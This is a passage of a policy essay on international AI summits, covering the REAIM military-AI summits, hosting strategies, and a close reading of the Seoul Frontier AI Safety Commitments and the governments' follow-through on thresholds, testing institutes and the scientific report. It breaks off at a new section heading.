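Spain was due to host the third REAIM summit in the second half of 2025 but held it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, "Pathways to Action", on the day. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the number at 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* now lists 45. South Korea is among them, but "Pathways to Action" is the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China has endorsed.

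The terms do not seem to have been especially demanding. Governments affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". RSIS noted that the governments left out three proposals from an expert commission attached to the summits: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. Spain thus avoided the subject of nuclear weapons, which had put China off in Seoul, but China stayed away anyway.

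Some delegates blamed the timing. Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made several countries wary of signing joint texts. RSIS mentioned the dispute over Greenland in particular. It rejected the idea that the UN process had drawn support away from REAIM, because the same two governments sponsored both and meant them to complement each other.

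Support for the norm looks strong or weak depending on where one counts. A vote of 167 to 5 is far past any tipping point, but it committed governments to little more than further discussion. When REAIM hosts asked countries to support more specific principles, 61 agreed in 2024 and 45 in 2026. This fall is more worrying than it would be for a statement about frontier developers, because the principles concern the endorsers' own armed forces. The summit in Spain ended without anyone announcing a fourth. REAIM has kept some continuity without a secretariat, partly because UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has advised successive hosts (UNIDIR 2026), but it still depends on another middle power being willing to host.

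### France and India

France had the strongest AI company of any host after Britain, Mistral, and used its summit to give AI companies a place alongside governments. It did so again at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) called this unprecedented and traced the strategy back to the Paris summit. A few weeks later, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a commission of about 44 members that pairs company executives with heads of state and government.

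Having leaders meet company executives in person may be the French practice that is spreading fastest, although the UN commission also follows an older model from broadband policy. It is unclear whether this helps hold companies to their promises, since leaders can ask executives awkward questions but executives can also lobby them. The G7 leaders' texts from Évian did not mention the group's own reporting scheme for AI developers, even though officials had updated it the month before.

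India was the first host from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) pointed out. Its summit's theme of access matched what many governments wanted. Organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why a host that needs governments' signatures might drop severe risk even if nobody lobbies against including it. But *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, observed that India's principles came with no means of holding anyone to account.

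### Switzerland and the case for a permanent structure

Switzerland seems to want to change how the summit series works as much as what it discusses. Its officials say the Geneva summit should establish "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance, Rediff reported. According to BAKOM, the government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who from 2016 to 2025 ran CERN, a permanent physics laboratory in which many governments share the costs and decisions. But the Swiss are not proposing a single institution for AI. Ambassador Thomas Schneider said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that no one institution or instrument could deal with all of the technology's problems and that countries would have to live with some complexity.

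Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a memo with six recommendations for making the series more durable. In July 2026, Velasco published a sequel with some of the same colleagues and several new ones. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* found that the series still relied on informal structures. The table compares the recommendations with the situation in 2026.

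| Recommendation in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Countries bid to host, regions take turns, and members choose two years ahead | Hosts named up to 2028 |
| A small permanent team supports each host's own staff | Secretariat still ad hoc |
| One track for leading AI countries and companies on advanced AI, another open to more countries on public benefits | Not adopted |
| The previous, current and next hosts plan the agenda together | Agendas still driven by the host, though the UAE is co-chair for Geneva |
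| Annual summits, with technical meetings in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva; the sequel still calls for technical meetings |
| Regular contact with the UN and the network of safety institutes | A UN dialogue now exists, and the Swiss say they want to avoid duplicating it |

Under the ambitious original timetable, governments had six months to name the next three hosts and start setting up the secretariat. A year and a half later, they had named two hosts beyond the summits already held, Switzerland and the UAE, and had no secretariat. This is not very surprising, because each host would have to give up some control for the benefit of later ones. The memo acknowledged that political will would matter more than any particular design.

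The memo proposing two tracks suggested 15 countries and the European Union as possible members of the track on advanced AI. The list included no country in Africa or Latin America, and it left out Switzerland, which is now trying to make the summit series permanent. Only members of that track could have bid to host, so Switzerland would not have been eligible. A small group may well be better at negotiating about frontier models, but India showed that a host can gain a lot of support by inviting countries outside that group.

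The most useful proposal for the Seoul company commitments is to track progress. Velasco and colleagues wanted the technical meetings between summits to check on earlier promises, and suggested that a secretariat could keep a record. Participants in a May 2026 workshop co-hosted by the Swiss communications office asked for reviews between summits, some independent monitoring, and a public register listing each commitment with a named owner and a timetable. Swiss officials did not promise a register, but Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), which recounts the workshop, reports that they were thinking about how to institutionalise the summit series and wanted continuity for its results.

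### How much leverage does a host have?

A sceptic could still doubt that hosting gives a middle power much influence. The countries with the leading companies can decline to sign, as the United States did in Paris and A Coruña. They can also build rival groups and offer members material benefits such as chips, which are worth more than the platform and public appearances with other leaders that a summit host can offer. Tanner and colleagues report that by the summer of 2026, the American-led Pax Silica alliance had 24 signatories and was preparing to fund projects. China had persuaded 29 countries to sign an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai.

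The hosts make this worse by resetting the agenda every year, as Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights organisation, complained. Velasco and colleagues also worried that later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than the British and Koreans did. A company that dislikes a promise can therefore wait for a host with different priorities.

Hosting a summit gives middle powers leverage because it forces others to take a public position by a set date. Britain could not regulate American or Chinese companies abroad, but it got both countries' governments to endorse a text about catastrophic risk. In Seoul, companies accepted a deadline that no legislature had set. These were achievements for countries with little direct control over the technology, but they do not show whether the deadline changed what the companies did.

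South Korea's record suggests that persistence also helps. South Korea and the Netherlands kept leading on military AI after each summit and brought the subject back to the UN a year later, even as the great powers lost interest. With the company commitments, South Korea and Britain handed the deadline to France, which did not report on who had met it, and the commitments lost their sponsors within nine months. But persistence on military AI did not keep the American vote, so it seems to work better for keeping a norm on the agenda than for winning over the states that matter most.

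The sceptics are right that a host cannot make the United States, China or their companies accept a norm, but they are less convincing on follow-up, where much depends on the host's choices. A declaration on severe risk in Geneva would need American agreement to be worth much, but a register of each company's promises would not. Switzerland could publish such a register under its own name, as the UK did with its chair's statement at Bletchley, without any other government having to sign it.

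## What exactly did companies promise in Seoul?

The companies made their promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a text with a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions. Much of it depends on judgements that only the company itself can make.

### Who signed

Four companies joined the original 16 on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the additions when the British government updated its list. The official page lists no additions since then.

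| Based in | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | Mistral AI | None |

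The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, claimed that the 16 companies represented the most significant AI companies in the world. That was roughly true of the United States but not of China. DeepSeek, whose app had sent Nvidia's share price down a few weeks before Nvidia signed, is not on the list. Neither are Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which develop their own models and also back Zhipu.ai. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), 17 Chinese developers adopted a separate set of domestic commitments, which include setting realistic baselines for risk.

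The text makes the Paris summit the deadline for publishing a safety framework and sets no separate timetable for companies that join late. The four late signatories joined on the Friday before the summit opened on Monday, so on a literal reading they had a weekend to publish their frameworks.

### The preamble

In the preamble, companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with the numbered paragraphs, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". There is no template for the framework. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides the contents of a good framework into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

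The companies also affirm eight existing "best practices":

- testing models for severe and novel threats by attacking them, with both internal and external teams (known as red-teaming)
- working towards sharing information
- investing in security against hackers and insiders, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- giving outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities
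- helping users tell whether audio or images come from AI
- reporting publicly what models can do, their limits, and which uses are appropriate
- prioritising research on risks to society
- using frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges

This list follows, in the same order, the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted those commitments in July 2023, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), and all seven also signed in Seoul. Eight more companies joined them that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Of these eight, Cohere and IBM were among the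 first Seoul signatories, and Nvidia signed later. The preamble therefore mostly repeated what nine of the first 16 signatories had already told the American government.

The White House text was more specific in places, listing dangers that red-teaming should cover, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Companies also intended those promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, whereas the Seoul text has no end date. But the White House commitments contain no thresholds and no stop clause, so a company could keep all eight and still release a model that it had found, and publicly reported, to be extremely dangerous.

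The idea of thresholds predates the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a research non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had also suggested nine processes for companies' safety policies. The Seoul commitments therefore asked 16 companies to do what a few had already begun.

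### The other Seoul pledge

The summit also produced a second company text, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is easily confused with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Fourteen companies joined the pledge on 22 May 2024, and Cisco joined that August, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Eight of the fourteen had also accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. The other six were Adobe, Salesforce and the Korean companies Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom.

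The pledge covers responsible development, innovation and fair access to the benefits of AI. Companies promise, among other things, to manage risks internally, work with small businesses and train people. They also commit to "sustaining our investment in developing state-of-the-art AI models", which is nearly the opposite of promising to stop developing them. The pledge has no thresholds or deadline, and most of it describes things a large technology company would expect to do anyway.

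### Paragraphs I to V: managing risk

In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how they might misuse it, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, but they do not promise to give outside evaluators access.

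The commitments do not name any severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ministers' statement from the same summit gave two examples: helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. Companies have had to draw up their own lists. Amazon's list, as reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers offensive cyber operations, automated AI research, and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

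Under paragraph II, companies set the thresholds and monitor how close their models are to them. A threshold can refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. Companies should explain how they chose each threshold and give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and respect relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The UK is not home to any of the signatories, since Google DeepMind's parent is American.

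Paragraph III requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds. These might include changing how a model behaves or securing its weights against theft.

Under Paragraph IV, a company must set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk, after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The wording is strong, but the same company sets the threshold, tests the model and decides whether the mitigations are good enough, so it can avoid having to stop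 at any of these steps.

Many companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens makes the model less dangerous to release, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge. If the threshold is purely a capability, a filter cannot bring the model back below it, and a strict reader would conclude that the company has to stop. Companies generally read their thresholds differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes frameworks as sets of "if-then commitments", in which reaching a capability triggers a particular response, such as stronger safeguards. This is a sensible way to run a safety policy, but it means that when a model crosses a threshold, the company usually does more work on it and seldom cancels it.

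In paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the preceding commitments, including by checking whether their mitigations still work and by drawing on new standards and science. The paragraph sets no minimum level of investment.

### Paragraphs VI to VIII: accountability and openness

In much of paragraphs II to IV, companies promise to write down their plans. They will "set out" thresholds and the processes they "intend to follow". A company could argue that it had kept these promises by publishing a document containing them, whatever it did next. Paragraph VI makes that argument harder because it commits companies to adhere to paragraphs I to V. It also commits them to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to keep their internal governance under review.

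The text does not require any particular structure, such as a risk committee or an independent auditor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that signatories had published against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. The scores reflect what companies wrote, and a company may have better arrangements than it describes.

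Paragraph VII requires companies to disclose publicly how they implement the first six paragraphs, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. They should share withheld information with trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate.

In paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their risks, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company that involves none of these groups can keep this promise by saying so. Critics could still use that admission to compare the company with other signatories.

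### What the text leaves to the company

Companies have the most discretion over thresholds. The text does not specify whether they should be absolute or depend on what competitors are doing, and several companies have chosen to consider competitors. In the versions Stelling and colleagues studied, Meta's criterion for stopping covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, and OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses allowing them to consider rivals' practices. Such clauses have a reasonable basis, because one company's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already on sale. But Stelling and colleagues warned that standards could then weaken across the industry, with each company pointing to the others.

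Vague thresholds are harder to defend. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without providing a way to measure them. The Seoul text lets companies choose their own thresholds, but it also requires that someone can tell when a model has crossed them. A framework that doesn't meet this requirement arguably breaks the promise, even if the company published it on time.

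The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times, qualifying testing before and during training, the use of outside evaluations, advice from home governments on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with trusted actors. Each company decides what is appropriate, because nobody else has that job. The commitments also use "will" for setting thresholds but only "should" for most of the conditions that would make those thresholds credible.

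The exception for commercial information lets a company withhold it only when the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, stressed that a company must therefore weigh the harm against the benefit and can't simply label something sensitive. He suggested that before a large training run, companies could disclose its dates, the computing power involved, and whether they expected the model to approach a threshold. They would already have this information, so disclosing it would take little effort. He also thought a company might tell the public that its security was sufficient and tell its government exactly how strong it was. His proposals seem reasonable, but the company still does the weighing, and outsiders can't check its decision without seeing the information.

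The preamble also lets companies' "approaches" to meeting the three outcomes "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. Companies needed some room to change their approaches because nobody in 2024 knew how best to test for dangerous capabilities. METR's index lists eight versions of Anthropic's policy since the summit.

It is less clear how far the permission goes. On a narrow reading, a company may rewrite its framework but remains committed to the eight paragraphs. But the preamble refers to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which suggests that the paragraphs are approaches too and may also evolve. On that reading, a company could drop even the stop clause if it explained why, and would remain committed only to the three outcomes: managing risks effectively, being accountable and being appropriately transparent. The narrow reading makes more sense of the stop clause,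 because a commitment for extreme cases does little if a company can drop it when one arises. The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments from its policy.

On either reading, the company owes the public its reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies do not always give them. Between February and August 2025, for instance, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and wrote instead that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications.

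### A model that crosses a biological-weapons threshold

Suppose a company has published a framework with this threshold: a model must not give someone with an undergraduate degree in biology substantial help in producing a pathogen that could cause mass casualties, unless adequate safeguards are in place. The company trains a new model that matches the best on the market, so the commitments apply. Tests before release show the model can provide such help. It usually refuses, but testers get past the refusals within a day.

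| Paragraph | What the company must do | What it may still do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess the risk before release | Leave out tests during training if it thinks them inappropriate | Whether it published an assessment, though rarely how hard the testers tried |
| II | Compare the result with its threshold | Keep a threshold that others find too high | Whether the threshold was public before the test |
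| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Choose any safeguards it considers adequate | Whether the safeguards match the framework, but not whether the weights are secure |
| IV | Continue only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold, and otherwise stop | Make that judgement itself | Whether it released the model, and how easily the safeguards fail |
| V | Keep improving its tests and safeguards | Decide how much to spend | Published research, but seldom budgets |
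| VI | Follow paragraphs I to V and give people responsibility for doing so | Let the executives who want the release approve it | Which roles the framework describes |
| VII | Be open about how it handled the case | Withhold details that would help an attacker | What it published, but not what it left out |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders played | Report that they played none | The explanation, and whether any named evaluator confirms it |

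The company could, for example, spend two months building and testing better filters, decide that the remaining risk is now below the threshold, and release the model. This would comply with paragraph IV if the company assessed the risk honestly. Once the model is on sale, outside researchers can try to break the filters. If they succeed in an afternoon, they will have shown that the safeguards are weak, but not that the company knew it. The company's own evidence may not settle the question either. Stelling and colleagues found no framework in which a company demonstrated in advance that its safeguards would be sufficient for its thresholds, or promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

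If the filters keep failing, the company has to stop. It would then have kept the most demanding promise in the text, and the public might never find out. Paragraph VII calls for openness about how the company implemented the stop clause, but the company could argue that describing the model's abilities would increase risk, in which case it should consider telling its government. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a model was shelved because of the clause or because it was too expensive to run.

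The company might also keep the model for its own staff. The text does not define "deploy", so the company could claim that internal use does not count. That defence would be weak if the company kept training the model, because the stop clause also covers development. But the wording would not clearly forbid staff from only using the finished model, for example to help write code for the next one.

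Finally, the company could raise the threshold, perhaps by counting only help to people without any scientific training. The permission to evolve would arguably cover this if the company published the change and its reasons. An outsider could tell that the change came shortly before the release only if the company had published and dated both versions of the framework. That timing would be fairly good evidence that the company had moved the threshold to fit the model.

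## What did governments promise in Seoul, and did they do it?

Under the Seoul company commitments, each company sets the thresholds at which it would stop. At the same summit, governments promised across three texts to work on thresholds of their own, connect their testing institutes and draw on a shared account of the science.

### The three texts

| Text | Who agreed it | Main promise |
|---|---|---|
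| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Support for AI safety institutes and for links between them |
| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, annexed to the declaration | The same leaders | An ambition to build an international network, and an intention to let shared scientific assessments guide policy |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit, and to work on testing guidelines |

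The leaders promised very little in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). They supported existing work on institutes and called for more cooperation. They only "note" the company commitments, so none of them agreed to check whether companies kept their word.

The ten countries were the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) said that most of the summit's texts came from a group of Western-allied democracies. That description fits the leaders' list better than the ministers', which includes Indonesia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

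China signed none of the three. Its officials did join the ministers' discussion of AI safety in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The British account gives no reason why China didn't sign. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, China later signed the Paris statement, but that statement no longer included the thresholds.

### Thresholds for severe risk

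The most specific promise is in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their examples of such risks were a model helping with chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

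Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies, under their commitments, would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would set the thresholds at which risks became severe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treated the ministers' plan as a sign that regulators might challenge the limits companies had chosen for themselves. A public threshold would have made those limits easier to criticise. A company that loosened its definition of a dangerous biological capability would have had to explain why it now differed from the one 27 governments had agreed on.

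Some think tanks pressed governments to follow through on the plan. CFG's *AI Risk Thresholds Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* asked each country at Paris to commit to developing standard thresholds, with the safety institutes doing much of the technical work. The Paris statement contains no such commitment. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the hosts ignored the Seoul promises "entirely". The article is openly hostile to the French summit, but the statement supports its complaint about thresholds.

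Nobody seems to have finished the work since. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds existed, twenty months after ministers had made it a goal. Governments missed the only date they had set themselves, so it is fair to say they did not keep this promise, though officials may have drafted proposals in private and an "ambition" is hard to break.

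Besides French indifference, vague wording was a problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observed that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", used of help with biological weapons, identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. The ministers' phrase, "meaningfully assist", has the same weakness. If two institutes ran the same experiment and found that novices with access to a model completed a third more of the steps in a laboratory procedure, one could call the result meaningful and the other minor, and nothing in the Seoul text would settle the disagreement.

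A usable threshold requires an estimate of how much more likely a model makes an attack, and a decision about how large an increase is too large. Researchers can help with the estimate. The paper on cyber threats recommends using Bayesian networks, statistical models that connect the probabilities of related events, to combine tests of a model with analysis of likely attackers and the damage they could do. The decision about how large an increase to accept is political, and a government that sets a number also admits that it will tolerate any increase below it.

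Governments have found it easier to regulate by computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Officials can know how much computing power a model will use before training starts, but they often learn what it can do only afterwards. Governments can use such a threshold to choose which models to examine, but not to decide which results should worry them. President Trump later repealed one of the rules Belfield cited, an executive order by President Biden.

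More recent proposals have moved away from thresholds. In October 2026 around 400 scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing advanced models during tests and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails" covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, and the AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before then.

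Working through the G20 would fix one defect of the Seoul plan, because the G20 includes China. But it also includes the United States, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails. The Seoul thresholds do not yet exist, so no government can have based a decision on them.

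### The network of institutes

The leaders' ambition to build a network of institutes had no deadline, but governments achieved it within six months, in November 2024. KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reported plans for the institutes to meet in San Francisco later that year and a South Korean pledge to create an institute. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it endorsed only the ministers' text. Germany and Italy endorsed the leaders' text but are represented only through the EU.

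Some of this would probably have happened without the Seoul summit. Britain had founded its institute six months earlier, and Freshfields noted that the network would build on partnerships that institutes had already announced.

The two best-known institutes then changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute was also to stop working on bias and free speech and focus on the most serious risks, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*, a Spanish-language article that reads like a translation of another outlet's story. If that is right, the institute moved closer to the subjects ministers had listed in Seoul, although it dropped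 "safety" from its name.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attacked "censorship and regulations" when he announced the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main job was more or less the same. The centre would still test models for risks and make voluntary agreements with companies. It may since have changed its name again. TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change* reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Two months later, the Associated Press called the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

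The network also dropped "safety" from its name. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives public trust, and the adoption of AI that should follow from it, as the reason for the work. NIST (2026), the American centre's parent agency, wrote that it would keep using the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

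The members have so far agreed on sensible but rather basic points. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including that evaluators should say what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat, and report how uncertain the results are. Members had not settled whether a test should come with a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the capability it measures could lead to real-world harm. This matters for the abandoned thresholds because, without such a theory, a high score shows that a model is capable but not that the risk is severe.

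In July 2026 the network met in Seoul again, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed its first best-practice document. The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, wrote it for outside evaluators who assess models for businesses and governments (NAAIMES, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, record what was done, and draw out the best performance a model is capable of, which evaluators call elicitation.

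The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers automated tests, in which another language model often marks the answers. These tests are easy to repeat and to compare between countries. They can show whether a model answers questions about viruses correctly, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a person could grow a virus with the model's help.

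Governments kept this promise. They built the network, it still meets, and the document is recognisably the sort of testing guideline ministers had planned, though it took two years and is about measurement in general more than severe risk. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, called the network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the summits. In 2024, Belfield had hoped the network would grow into an international agency that would monitor whether countries kept to agreed safeguards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The network has no such powers, and there is no clear case of a government changing a policy because of something it produced.

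The British institute alone has had more visible influence. In late 2026 it gave a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a cyberattack test that staff had expected to use for several months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. Burnham had the results before he made his statement on 30 November. He also had a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) about the growing risks, and the government published it that day.

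Burnham called for guardrails and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute's evidence very likely contributed, but a cyberattack had also taken some of the welfare department's services offline the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. The Seoul summit had little influence on either the test or the committee. Britain set up the institute before the summit and would presumably have run the test without a network.

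### The shared scientific report

Ministers had an easier task with the science because the work had already begun. A panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio had produced an interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in time for the Seoul summit. Ministers welcomed it as independent, looked forward to a final version before Paris, and resolved to support later reports. The full report was ready for the Paris summit, and a further edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, followed in February 2026.

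That is enough to say that governments kept the ministers' promise. The leaders went further in the Statement of Intent, where they said they intended to use assessments such as this report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". There is little evidence that they have. Transformer reported that the French organisers gave the report a side event in Paris while featuring company executives most prominently. A host that wanted the science to guide policy would be unlikely to do that. National policies have also not become noticeably more aligned since 2024, as the American government has moved far from Europe's position on regulation.

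When Burnham explained why he was worried in November 2026, Downing Street credited his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and did not mention the international report. A prime minister probably finds last week's test of a particular model more persuasive than a literature review, especially when models improve faster than the review comes out. Officials may still have read the report and changed their minds without citing it, but that would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

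Transformer compared the safety report's intended role to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's findings go to governments that negotiate every year under a treaty, but nobody at the AI summits has to respond to the safety report.

The safety report also has a competitor in the UN's scientific panel on AI, which released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first UN dialogue on AI. Finlay, who helped lead a session of that dialogue, wanted the panel to work with the institutes' network and existing reviews, including the safety report, because these efforts had been "moving in isolation". The safety report has a longer record on severe risks than the UN panel, and governments that care about those risks would lose something if the panel's broader assessment replaced it.

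### Institutions and national budgets

The Seoul record gives some support to the view that institutions outlast declarations. Ministers put the plans for thresholds and for testing guidelines in the same document. Nobody's job depended on the thresholds, so when France lost interest, no one was left to continue the work on them. The institutes had staff, budgets and directors with a reason to arrange the next meeting. The British institute has survived two changes of prime minister, and the American one has survived an administration that dislikes the word "safety" in its original name. Henry de Zoete, who worked on the Bletchley and Seoul summits, now runs the British institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting good technical staff despite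 paying less than companies do.

However, an institute can survive while its government changes its purpose or underfunds it. The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. Membership of the network also does not stop one government from obstructing another. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. The administration relented the next month. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate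 AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The objection is especially strong because so much of what survives from Seoul depends on one country. Britain coordinates the network, has the best-funded institute in it and, according to Finlay, pays for the safety report. The British government's latest budget adds £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, but a later government could cut that money without breaking anything its predecessors signed in Seoul.

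## In what sense can a voluntary promise bind?

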